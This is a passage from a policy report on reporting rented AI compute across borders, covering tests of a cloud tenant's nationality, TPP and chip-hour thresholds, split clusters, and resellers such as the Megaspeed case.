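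The host state should file the main report because its regulator can visit the site and inspect the operator's records. If the host refuses to take part, the operator's home state should file the report instead. The United States could require a report from Oracle about its chips in Johor, and the United Kingdom could require one from Nscale about Norway. Richardson and colleagues' results suggest that this backup could cover a large share of the world's data centers, though the host's laws might forbid the operator from handing over customer records. The backup would not help in the Malaysian example because the operator is Malaysian. Japan could question the owner, but the owner might know only the reseller's name.

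The tenant's country will often be the hardest entry to fill in. If a Singapore subsidiary of a company in China rents 2,000 chips, a register based only on where the tenant is incorporated would add all 2,000 to Singapore's total and none to China's.

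## Determining a customer's nationality

A company can have a different nationality under each legal test. Suppose a Chinese company's subsidiary, incorporated in Singapore, rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia. The subsidiary is Singaporean by place of incorporation and Chinese by ultimate parent. If its engineers work in Kuala Lumpur, a test based on users' location would make it Malaysian.

When operators have a duty to report foreign tenants, the best first test of a tenant's nationality is where the company at the top of its ownership chain has its headquarters. Operators can usually check this at modest cost, and a tenant can't change the result just by registering a new company. But the test works badly for some joint ventures and funds, so a treaty also needs a fallback.

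### Place of incorporation

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied the incorporation test in its 1970 Barcelona Traction judgment. Barcelona Traction was a Canadian holding company whose subsidiaries supplied electricity in Spain. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who Belgium said held most of the shares. The judges rejected the claim by 15 votes to 1, holding that the right to bring it traditionally belongs to the state under whose law the company is incorporated and where it has its registered office, which was Canada.

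The judges worried that shareholders' governments would bring competing claims, especially because shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands. A register of compute would face a similar problem if a tenant's nationality could change with every share sale. But the judgment decided only which state could bring a claim for harm to a company, so governments can use other tests of nationality for other purposes.

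An operator can look up a tenant's place of incorporation in a company register within minutes, but a nationality test based on incorporation misses foreign subsidiaries. ByteDance's rental in Norway would count as Singaporean because the tenant is Spring, its Singapore subsidiary. Even ByteDance's holding company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

### Headquarters and ultimate parent

Since November 2023, US chip controls have depended on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule later moved this license requirement into a worldwide licensing section of the EAR. When BIS gave up enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, states that the requirement still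 applies everywhere outside the United States. A supplier would therefore need a license to deliver a B200 to Spring in Norway.

That guidance concerned shipments of chips, but the November rule applies the same tests to cloud tenants. In answers to exporters' questions about its 2023 chip rules, BIS also used these tests to explain when a company relying on the Notified Advanced Computing license exception had to notify the agency.

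A headquarters test identifies ByteDance as Chinese because it is based in Beijing, despite its incorporation in the Cayman Islands. Applying the test to a customer's ultimate parent also identifies Spring as Chinese. Using both checks can still miss a company with a large Chinese minority shareholder, or one whose founders have moved its management out of China.

The guidance doesn't define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent". A company could claim its headquarters are at its registered office, where its board meets, or where its senior managers work. A treaty should use the senior managers' workplace, because relocating managers costs much more than moving a board meeting. Many tax treaties use a similar idea, the "place of effective management".

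For a listed company, an annual report may be enough to check both tests. A private company may have to supply an ownership chart and supporting documents. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) advises exporters and resellers to investigate customers' corporate structure and headquarters. Crowell & Moring recommends also tracing the ultimate beneficial owners, which seems to be more than the test requires, since an ultimate parent is a company and a beneficial owner is a person.

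BIS also assured "bona fide operators" of data centers that they could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice", but did not define the term. The law firm Baker McKenzie read this as apparent relief for operators that had obtained chips contrary to the guidance, but still advised them to review their obligations whenever they took on new clients or added capacity.

### Can a company have several ultimate parents?

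Exporters have been asking since 2023 whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, according to Baker McKenzie, and the May 2026 guidance didn't settle the question. BIS wrote of "an ultimate parent company" in one place and "ultimate parent companies" in another. The law firm thinks the plural arguably prolongs the debate. But the plural is weak evidence that one company can have several ultimate parents, because BIS was writing about "entities", each of which could have just one.

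Whether a tenant can have more than one ultimate parent matters most when a Chinese and a Japanese company each own half of it. If only one is allowed, an operator might decide that this tenant has none, and the Chinese owner would not count. If several are allowed, the Chinese company is an ultimate parent and the tenant falls under the rule.

A voting threshold would remove much of the doubt. At most one owner can hold more than half the votes in a company, while two can each hold at least half and four can each hold at least a quarter. If a treaty defined a parent as an owner with more than half the votes, a company could have at most one ultimate parent, but the treaty would need a separate rule for equal partners.

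### Share of ownership

BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, contains the clearest US ownership test. It extended the restrictions on Entity List companies to any foreign company in which they own at least 50%, and did the same for companies on a list of military end users and for certain sanctioned parties.

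BIS previously restricted a subsidiary only if it was on the list itself or was not legally distinct from a listed company. A listed company could get around this by creating a new foreign company, which BIS then had to find and list too.

The rule adds up direct and indirect stakes. If three listed companies each own 20% of a tenant, their combined 60% brings it under the rule. BIS modeled the rule on the US Treasury's test for sanctions, which checks each link in an ownership chain separately. If a sanctioned company owns 50% of a second company, which owns 50% of a tenant, the Treasury's test covers the tenant because both links reach 50%, even though the sanctioned company's economic share of the tenant is only 25%.

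This method starts from a list of names, so it would be harder to use as a test of nationality. An operator would first have to decide the nationality of every large owner. A 50% ownership test might also not count ByteDance as Chinese, based on figures that TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, gave Congress in 2023. He said that global institutional investors owned about 60% of ByteDance, its founder 20% and its employees 20%.

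BIS acknowledged that checking ownership under its rule could take more time and resources than searching a list, especially when a listed owner is privately held. Exporters had an affirmative duty to determine who owned the other parties, and BIS could penalize them for a violation even if it was an honest mistake. If they couldn't determine what percentage listed companies owned, they had to resolve the doubt, apply for a license or find an exception before going ahead.

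ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* says that in such a license application, the exporter had to name the listed owners, give their ownership percentages and explain how it had worked them out. If it didn't know the percentages, it had to describe its checks and explain why they had failed. A notice about a tenant could include the same details. The law firm also pointed out that BIS had not said how much checking it expected when nothing about a customer looked suspicious. A treaty should specify how much is required in that case.

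#### Is the Affiliates Rule in force?

The Affiliates Rule is not in force as of early December 2026. It applied for six weeks, from September 29 to November 10, 2025, when BIS suspended it for a year. The suspension was a concession in trade talks with China, but it covered all countries, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The Federal Register notice (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026.

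BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. The rule will apply again after that unless BIS extends the suspension further or changes the rule. BIS has not yet acted on the public comments it received. The suspension doesn't affect the headquarters and ultimate-parent tests, which are in other parts of the EAR.

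If the rule returns, cloud hosting may require authorization when it gives a customer access to controlled technology and a listed company owns at least half of that customer, according to the National Law Review. A lease of chips doesn't normally include such technology.

### Actual control

A company can control another without owning half of it. Some Chinese internet businesses, for example, have long used contracts to give an offshore holding company control of companies in China that it doesn't own. Such control alone would not bring a company under the Affiliates Rule. BIS treated a large minority stake or overlapping board membership as a warning sign that called for more checks.

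Banks have more experience identifying who controls a customer, because rules against money laundering require them to identify the customer's beneficial owners. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, defines beneficial owners as the people who ultimately own or control the customer. A bank looks first for people with a controlling ownership stake, for which many countries use a threshold of 25%. If that leaves doubt, it looks for people who control the company in other ways. If it finds nobody, it records a senior manager, who may have little real power over the company.

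These standards could help an operator find out who makes a tenant's decisions, but they don't determine the tenant's nationality. If a Canadian citizen owns a company and runs it from Shanghai, the beneficial owner is Canadian and the headquarters are in China. The location of the headquarters is more informative for a register of compute.

Control is also among the most expensive things to check, because the evidence may be in private contracts. When the Pentagon moved to extend foreign-ownership disclosure to 38,000 contractors, procurement groups and government-contract attorneys warned that this could delay purchases, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. A duty limited to large compute rentals would affect far fewer companies.

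The November rule's due diligence already includes some of this work. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires checks on ownership or control by "persons in" D:5 countries or Macau, which is broader than the headquarters and ultimate-parent tests that trigger a license requirement. An operator may therefore have to ask about a 30% Chinese stake that wouldn't by itself require a license.

### Being subject to a state's jurisdiction

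The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act uses a broad test. According to IAPS, it covers the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, entities located or headquartered in those countries, and any person subject to their jurisdiction. The test also includes Hong Kong and Macau.

The argument for such a test is that a government may be able to compel anyone within its reach. A 2017 Chinese law, for example, requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A company that has moved its headquarters to Singapore but left its engineers in Beijing may still have to obey orders from the Chinese government.

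A test based on which governments have jurisdiction over a customer might classify a German carmaker with a factory in Shanghai as Chinese, because China has jurisdiction over the factory. A multinational company is subject to the jurisdiction of every country where it operates, so the test can't assign it to just one. A cloud operator can easily ask where a customer has offices, but it would need lawyers in several countries to work out which governments could compel the customer to do what.

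### Location and citizenship of users

The US Commerce Department based its June 2026 letter to Anthropic on users' citizenship, which the company had no quick way to check. Deemed-export rules are also based on citizenship.

Checking users' location catches engineers who log in from China for a nominally non-Chinese tenant. It misses the same engineers if they fly to Kuala Lumpur or disguise their internet addresses. Checking every user's citizenship would be expensive and intrusive. Neither test should decide a corporate tenant's nationality, but an operator that notices most logins coming from an unexpected country should ask the tenant why.

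### How the tests handle five hard cases

The following hypothetical tenants each rent 2,000 H100s for 90 days in Malaysia:

1. **A company that moved.** Chinese founders started an AI company in Beijing. They later created a Singapore company to own it and moved there with the senior managers. The founders are still Chinese citizens and own 60% of the Singapore company, which is the tenant. Half of its engineers are in Beijing.
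2. **A joint venture.** A Chinese and a Japanese company each own half of a company in Singapore. Both have sent engineers there.
3. **A company owned by a fund.** An investment fund registered in the Cayman Islands owns all of a Singapore start-up. A firm in New York manages the fund and makes its decisions. American investors supplied 40% of the money, Gulf investors 25%, Chinese investors 20% and Japanese investors 15%.
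4. **A university laboratory.** A laboratory at a public university in Norway pays for the chips with a grant from a Chinese company. Its researchers come from ten countries.
5. **A tenant sold during its lease.** A Chinese company buys all of a Malaysian-owned tenant on day 30 and leaves its managers and staff in place.

| Test | Company that moved | Joint venture | Fund-owned company | University laboratory | Tenant sold on day 30 |
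|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | Norway | Malaysia |
| Headquarters | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | Norway | Malaysia |
| Ultimate parent | Singapore | None, or both China and Japan | Cayman Islands or United States | Norway | Malaysia, then China |
| At least 50% ownership | China | China and Japan | Cayman Islands, or no country if traced to investors | Norway | Malaysia, then China |
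| Control | China | China and Japan | United States | Norway | Malaysia, then China |
| Direct jurisdiction | Singapore and China | Singapore | Singapore | Norway | Malaysia |
| Users' location | Singapore and China | Singapore | Singapore | Norway | Malaysia |
| Users' citizenship | Mostly Chinese | Chinese and Japanese | Mixed | Ten countries | Mostly Malaysian |

In each case, the tenant is incorporated and headquartered in the same country, outside China. In three of the cases, however, Chinese founders or a Chinese company own at least half of the tenant by the end of the lease.

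The company that moved is the hardest case. If its managers really run it from Singapore, it would be unfair to call it Chinese forever because of its founders' passports. Its classification by ownership could also change easily. If a treaty counted people by their latest citizenship or permanent residency, as US deemed-export rules do, the founders would count as Singaporean owners once they became permanent residents there. But the company may have moved mainly to obtain chips, and half of its engineers are still in Beijing.

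For the fund, asking who makes the decisions is more useful than tracing the money, because investors in such funds usually have no say in how a start-up uses its computers. No single nationality accounts for 50% of the fund, and the Cayman Islands are only where it is registered.

The university has no shareholders, and the laboratory isn't a separate legal entity. The Chinese company's grant doesn't make the laboratory Chinese either. If the grant contract lets the company use the chips or decide what the laboratory trains on them, the notice should name the company as another user.

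### A simple first test and a fallback

A treaty could use a first test with two steps:

1. Start with the tenant. If one company, fund or public body holds more than half the votes in it, move up to that owner. Repeat until nobody above holds a majority.
2. Record the country where the senior managers of the organization at the top work. For a fund, use the headquarters of the firm that manages it.

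This rule assigns Spring to China, the start-up owned by the fund to the United States, and the university laboratory to Norway. It also works for ByteDance, because having shareholders around the world doesn't change where its managers work. A tenant is foreign if the rule assigns it to a different country from the one where the chips are.

The fallback covers organizations at the top that have powerful minority owners but no majority owner. For these, the notice should also list the home country of every company, fund or public body that holds at least 25% of the votes, can appoint at least half of the board or can direct the organization by contract. The joint venture's notice would then list China and Japan as well as Singapore.

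In that case, governments should count all 2,000 chips once, under a separate heading for shared control. They should not credit 1,000 to each partner, because both might get a complete copy of any model the venture trains.

The 25% threshold is a compromise, because a lower one would identify more shareholders with influence but produce long lists of financial investors. The fallback also ignores a Chinese company's 40% stake in a tenant with an American majority owner. That is reasonable unless the Chinese shareholder can use the chips, in which case the notice should name it as a user.

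A nationality test that left out individual shareholders would protect their privacy and avoid judging companies by their founders' citizenship, but it would miss a Singapore company owned personally by the head of a Chinese laboratory. Customers should therefore have to declare any other company under the same owner that will use the chips or receive the models trained on them.

The tenant should make a signed declaration, since it knows its owners best, and the operator should compare it with company registers and annual reports. When a last-minute booking leaves too little time to examine a complicated ownership chain, the operator could let the lease start and report the nationality as "not established" until it has an answer. Counting such a tenant as domestic would reward companies that hide their owners.

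### When a change of nationality should be reported

An operator should report a change when the first test gives a new country or the fallback adds or removes one. This would cover the sale of a tenant, a parent company's move to another country and a new partner that gets 25% of the votes. Ordinary share trading, new investors in a fund and hiring foreign engineers wouldn't count.

Changes back to domestic ownership also need to be reported. Otherwise, a Malaysian company that bought out its Chinese parent would still count toward the foreign total until its lease ended.

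For a sale, the duty should begin when the purchase closes, because that is usually when the buyer takes control. The parties may have signed the contract months earlier, and reporting it then could leak a confidential deal that never goes through. A tenant can still warn its operator in advance so that the report is ready.

In the fifth case, the Chinese buyer gets the remaining 60 days of the lease, or 2.88 million chip-hours. It also gets any model the tenant trained during the first 30 days. The report should include the lease's original start date and full size so that a government doesn't underestimate what the buyer gained.

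When a company moves its headquarters, the notice should keep the old country as a second entry for two years. The exact period is arbitrary, but without the second entry, a Chinese company could move its managers to Singapore shortly before booking chips and disappear from the Chinese total.

Operators can't report changes they don't know about, so their contracts should require tenants to disclose them. For multi-year leases, operators should also repeat the check once a year. Regulators are still adjusting how often banks should do this. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that in November 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, proposed changing how often banks must collect beneficial-owner information for business accounts. A bank may have many business accounts to check, but an operator would have to repeat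 the check only for its largest tenants.

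## Choosing a unit and a threshold for rented compute

An operator that has identified a tenant as foreign still has to report how much compute the tenant is getting. It could report the number of chips, their combined speed, the hours the tenant has them or the arithmetic they do. Governments should use total processing performance (TPP) for notice before a lease starts and chip-hours for reports afterwards. They can then estimate the arithmetic themselves.

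### What each unit measures

| Unit | What it measures | Who can record it | When they know it | How a tenant can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved chips | Accelerators set aside for the tenant | Operator | At booking | Rent fewer, faster chips |
| Reserved TPP | Peak speed of those chips | Operator, from the number and model | At booking | Split the order, or keep a smaller block for years |
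| Chip-hours | How long the tenant has the chips | Operator, from its bills | At booking for reservations, afterwards for on-demand use | Rent faster chips or use several accounts |
| FLOP | Arithmetic done | Tenant precisely, operator roughly | Afterwards | Leave out some of the work |

FLOP is the closest of the four units to what a tenant gets out of the chips, but it is the hardest for anyone else to check. A developer can estimate the FLOP in a training run as six times the number of model parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The operator doesn't normally see the parameter or token count. Heim and colleagues think the operator could probably estimate the total from hardware data it already has, but a tenant could dispute the estimate. The tenant could also declare only the final training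 run and leave out failed runs and experiments.

Limits in FLOP are awkward to apply. Under conditions still in the EAR in August 2026, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, certain approved data centers could fine-tune a controlled model using no more than 25% of the operations in its original training. For a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An operator would need to know the original training total, which the developer might keep secret, and could confirm the fine-tuning total only after the fine-tuning had finished.

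### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP?

Nvidia's data sheet for the SXM version of the H100, the one in most large clusters, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The TPP definition excludes the shortcut, which halves the speed to 1,979 trillion:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The chip does half as many 16-bit operations, about 989 trillion a second, so the 16-bit calculation gives the same TPP.

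The US remote access rule of November 2026 applies to amounts "greater than 12,000,000" TPP, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. At 15,832 TPP each, 757 H100s total 11,984,824 TPP and 758 total 12,000,656, so the 758th chip crosses the threshold. An operator that mistakenly included the speedup from sparsity would put the limit at 378 chips instead of 757.

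The number is much lower for newer chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100, PCIe version | 12,104 | 991 |
| H100, SXM version | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 in a standard eight-chip server | 36,000 | 333 |
| B200 in a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 300 |
| B300 in a GB300 rack | 60,000 | 200 |

If the threshold were 757 chips of any model, a tenant could rent more than twice as much computing power by choosing B200s. Chip names can also be ambiguous. A GB200 is a board with two B200s, so a contract for "300 GB200s" might mean 300 accelerators or 600. A notice should therefore give the exact model and the number of accelerators. Governments should also publish a table of TPP values for both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, so that every operator uses the same figures.

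**Lower-precision arithmetic** explains the last row. Developers increasingly use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers because chips can process them faster. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, US rules use the highest value. The B300 in a GB300 rack has a TPP of 60,000 because of its 4-bit speed. At 8 bits its TPP would be 40,000, and it is no faster than the B200 in a GB200 rack. A tenant that trains in 8-bit arithmetic therefore reaches the threshold with a third fewer B300s than B200s, even though each chip does the training at the same speed.

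TPP also doesn't account for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but moves data in and out of memory about 40% faster, which often matters more for inference than peak speed. TPP is still a good enough measure for deciding who has to file, as long as the filer names the chip in the notice.

### From capacity to operations

A government can turn a notice into an estimate of the arithmetic with one formula:

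FLOP = peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds × chips

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on average. It is always below 100% because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs. A common assumption for large training runs is 40%. For the Malaysian lease of 2,000 H100s, with 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, the formula gives:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 2,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

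| H100s | TPP | Chip-hours in 90 days | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 757 | 12.0 million | 1.64 million | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2,000 | 31.7 million | 4.32 million | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 3,500 | 55.4 million | 7.56 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The FLOP column is much less certain than the others. For the 2,000 chips, it would be 4.6 × 10²⁴ at 30% utilization and 7.7 × 10²⁴ at 50%. The number format matters even more. If the tenant trained in 8-bit arithmetic at the same 40%, the total would double to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The same lease could therefore fall below or above the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold depending on the tenant's number format, which the operator might never see.

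For training, 757 H100s is a low threshold. In 90 days, that many chips could do about 2.3% of 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model when it came out in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours to train on H800s, according to its technical report. H800s have the same peak speed as H100s at this precision, and 757 chips would take about five months to supply that many hours. The threshold makes more sense for running models, which the Bureau of Industry and Security also wanted to cover, and it suits a notice requirement well because filing a notice is a small burden for an operator.

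A threshold in TPP does not account for how long the chips are rented. A tenant that rents 2,000 H100s for one day is far above the threshold but gets only 48,000 chip-hours. A tenant that rents 700 H100s for five years stays below it and gets 30.7 million chip-hours, enough for about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is seven times as much as the Malaysian lease provides.

### Splitting a cluster among five sites

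Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at each of five data centers. Each site provides 11.1 million TPP, which is within the US threshold. Together they provide 55.4 million, more than four times the threshold, and could do about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

The company would have some trouble using the five sites as one cluster, because ordinary training needs very fast links. In distributed training, each site can train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. For a trillion-weight model, sending a copy once an hour would take about 1% of each hour at 400 gigabits per second, but almost half at 10 gigabits per second. Combining results less often saves time but can make the model worse.

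Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training could spread one large run across several groups of around 5,000 chips, so governments may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. They were considering well-funded states cheating on a treaty, and such states would accept more inconvenience than most cloud customers.

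According to Morrison Foerster, the US rule adds data centers together only if they are linked to work as a unified whole, "including through digital links". Whether the rule catches the five sites depends on who connects them.

If one operator sells the five sites as a single cluster, the rule almost certainly counts them together. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart with 12 strands of optical fiber and presents them to customers as one cluster. Operators have good reason to build more clusters like this because power, land and permits for large single sites are scarce.

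The rule is less clear if one operator runs the five sites separately and the tenant uses its own software to balance work and copy data among them. The words "digital links" could cover that arrangement. But the definition describes the facilities, and the operator may not know what the tenant's software does.

If five unrelated operators each rent out 700 chips, the rule probably doesn't apply, because none provides more than the threshold and each may be unaware of the others. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold and the way BIS adds up sites as key issues for companies to raise in their comments, so BIS may still clarify the definition.

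### Totals per tenant or per site

A notice between states should be based on the total compute each tenant rents across all sites, whether or not those sites are linked, because a tenant can change the links with software.

Totals per site can also flag the wrong customers. If 40 unrelated foreign start-ups each rent 20 H100s in one building, the site total is 12.7 million TPP, which is above the 12 million threshold, although no customer has enough chips to be of much interest. The company with 3,500 chips at five sites would not be flagged.

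An operator should therefore add up all the compute a tenant rents from it across all sites and countries. It should treat companies with the same ultimate parent as one tenant. If the second of two leases takes the total past the threshold, the notice should cover both.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, counted computing power by company for some purposes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, certain approved companies had a TPP allowance for each country in which they installed chips. Splitting chips among buildings in Malaysia would not have raised a company's limit, but spreading them across five countries would have, so a worldwide total is better for rentals.

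Operators should also count chips used by their own affiliates. Otherwise, a foreign AI company could buy a Malaysian operator and stop appearing in its reports. Heim and colleagues similarly think that AI companies that run their own data centers should not escape oversight by calling the use internal.

An operator cannot calculate how much compute a tenant rents from other operators, so the tenant should have to declare its other large rentals when it books. Governments could later compare the declaration with the other operators' reports, if all the operators identified the tenant in the same way.

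Even a complete total of rentals leaves out chips that the tenant owns. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. If a company rented 700 H100s in Malaysia and owned several thousand in Virginia, the rental notices would show only the 700.

### How thresholds age

A fixed TPP threshold covers more customers as chips improve. It allows 757 H100s but only 200 of the B300s in GB300 racks. Renting also gets cheaper. Renting 757 H100s for 90 days would cost $8.2 million at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, but $2.6 million at the $1.60 that Tencent is reportedly paying Oracle, though the type of chip in that deal is unknown. If prices keep falling, ordinary businesses will start to cross the threshold and regulators will receive many more notices about harmless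 work.

Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the main difficulties for verification, because it lets developers train an equally capable model with less compute. A threshold that rose automatically with chip speeds might therefore miss models that governments care about.

BIS tried a schedule in the Diffusion Rule. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defense think tank IDSA, shows one type of company allowance rising from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.69 billion (about 170,000 H100s) in the second quarter of 2026. Companies could plan around such a schedule, but BIS would have had to guess more than a year ahead how fast chips would improve.

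The same rule set some limits as percentages. Certain companies could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside a list of close partners. A percentage doesn't need updating as chips get faster, but it would work badly for rentals. With a 7% reporting threshold, an operator with 1,000 chips would have to report a tenant renting 71, while an operator with a million chips could rent 70,000 to one tenant without reporting it.

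Governments would do better to review the threshold each year, looking at how many notices they received, how many were useful, and what a tenant could now train or run with the threshold amount. If they raise the threshold, the change should apply only to new leases, so that existing ones stay on the register until they end. Each notice names the chip model and the number of chips, so governments could still compare old notices with new ones.

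### A threshold for each unit

The unit for advance notice should be reserved TPP, because the operator knows it before the tenant logs in and can calculate it without looking at the tenant's work. A sensible starting threshold is 12,000,000 TPP per tenant, because US law already requires many operators to work out whether they exceed that figure. The notice should also give the start and end dates, so that a government can calculate the planned chip-hours.

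Later reports should measure use in chip-hours, listed by chip model. Operators should file them every quarter for each foreign tenant above a lower threshold. One possible threshold comes from the Diffusion Rule, which, according to JD Supra, required notice before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more under one of its license exceptions. That is about 200 H100s, or roughly 437,000 chip-hours over 90 days. The same TPP in standard B200s comes to roughly 192,000 chip-hours.

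The lower threshold catches much of what the advance notice misses. Each of the five operators with 700 chips would report about 1.5 million chip-hours, and governments could add these reports to get the total of 7.56 million. The tenant that kept 700 chips for five years would appear in every quarterly report. A company would have to split 3,500 H100s among at least 18 operators to stay below both thresholds for 90 days. A tenant could still keep 200 H100s for years without appearing in any report, so governments may want to add an annual total later.

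Operators can't give advance notice of on-demand use, but that use should count toward the quarterly total. An operator should also send an immediate notice if an on-demand customer is using more than 12,000,000 TPP at once and has passed the quarterly chip-hour threshold. Because of the second condition, a film studio that needs 2,000 H100s for an afternoon would not trigger an immediate notice.

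For reserved chips, operators should report all the hours the tenant had them, including idle hours. The tenant could have used the chips during those hours, and billed hours are harder to dispute than a measurement of activity.

Chip-hours are also useful to an auditor because a data center has a limited number of them in any period. The auditor can compare that number with the chip-hours in the data center's records, a check Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". A data center with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If its records account for 20 million of them, at most 1.6 million are left for undeclared work, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization. FLOP reports alone would not allow this check, because a low total might just mean that the chips ran inefficiently.

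For the Malaysian lease, the operator would give notice of 2,000 H100s, or 31.7 million TPP, for 90 days. Its later reports would total 4.32 million chip-hours if the lease ran its full term, or 2.88 million if the operator cut the subsidiary off on day 60. These figures would be correct even if the operator knew only the Singapore reseller's name, but until someone identified the subsidiary, governments could not add them to its other rentals.

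## Tracing the user behind resellers, sub-leases and compute marketplaces

An operator knows the company that signs its contract and pays its bills. If that company resells the computing power, the operator may never learn who uses the chips. In the Malaysian example, a notice based only on the operator's records would name the Singapore reseller.

Neither the reseller nor the operator has much reason to change this. Resellers guard their customer lists because an operator that knew the names could sell to those customers directly. The operator earns the same money whether or not it knows the names.

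The best remedy is to make the last company in the chain report its customer and record any hours nobody can explain as foreign compute with no established user. This would still miss small users and anyone behind a convincing front company.

### Four kinds of intermediary

**A reseller of cloud accounts** buys service from a large cloud provider and sells it to its own customers, often with local billing and support. The customers log in to the provider's systems. The provider may know that one account used eight GPUs for a month but have to ask the reseller whose account it is.

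**A company that sub-lets a cluster** leases all the machines and divides them among its customers with its own software. If it rents 1,500 of a cluster's 2,000 H100s to a Chinese laboratory and the other 500 to a Malaysian bank, the cluster's operator still has one tenant with 2,000 chips.

**A marketplace** matches owners of spare chips with people who want to use them for a few hours or days. It may own no chips and be incorporated in a country where none of the machines are located, so a law written for data centers might not cover it.

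**A pooled network** uses software to spread jobs over machines with many different owners. Some take payment in cryptocurrency and have no central company. The links between the machines are usually too slow to train a large model by ordinary methods, so these networks matter more for small jobs.

| Intermediary | Who has identity records | Who has usage logs | Where reporting stops |
|---|---|---|---|
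| Account reseller | The reseller | The cloud provider, for each account | At the reseller's name |
| Company sub-letting a cluster | That company | That company; the operator can measure only the machines | At that company's name |
| Marketplace | The marketplace | The chip owner, with rental times at the marketplace | At a username, unless the marketplace reports |
| Pooled network | Possibly nobody | Each owner, for its own machine | At each machine |

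A chain can include several of these. A marketplace might list part of a cluster that somebody has already leased and sub-let.

The US rule of November 2026 covers indirect access, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of who must investigate their customers includes only data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters. A reseller with no chips and no data center isn't on that list, though it might still need a license as an "other party making the transfer".

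### Amazon's cloud and state-linked Chinese buyers

Chinese institutions were using account resellers well before that rule. Hale's *Chinese firms are gaining access to top US technology and AI* describes a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents. In those documents, at least 11 state-linked entities sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four of them named AWS as their provider and reached it through local intermediaries.

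AWS responded that it complied with all applicable US laws. That was probably true, since BIS did not then treat cloud access as an export. It is unclear whether AWS knew who the users were.

Shenzhen University spent only 200,000 yuan ($28,000). At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, this would buy 5,600 chip-hours, or about eight H100s for a month. That is roughly 1% of the quarterly reporting threshold of 437,000 chip-hours suggested earlier, so the university would not appear in any report even if every intermediary cooperated.

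### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, operated on a far larger scale. It became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023. Late that year, its owner, Alice Huang, transferred it to another Singapore firm, Swiftdata, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

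The best evidence about Megaspeed's customers comes from 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which Reuters reviewed. They record $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US export controls on China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Some of the largest transactions were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. These include a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems and a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 systems. Both amended an agreement to supply computing power, so Apex was apparently renting the machines.

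Each entry comes to about $3.45 million per system, which suggests the systems are racks of 72 accelerators rather than eight-chip servers. If so, the 440 systems would contain 31,680 accelerators, nearly as many as ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia.

The records don't show who ultimately used this computing power, whether Chinese companies logged in remotely, or whether any hardware reached China. Apex may itself have been an intermediary, because Alibaba both trains its own models and rents out computing power.

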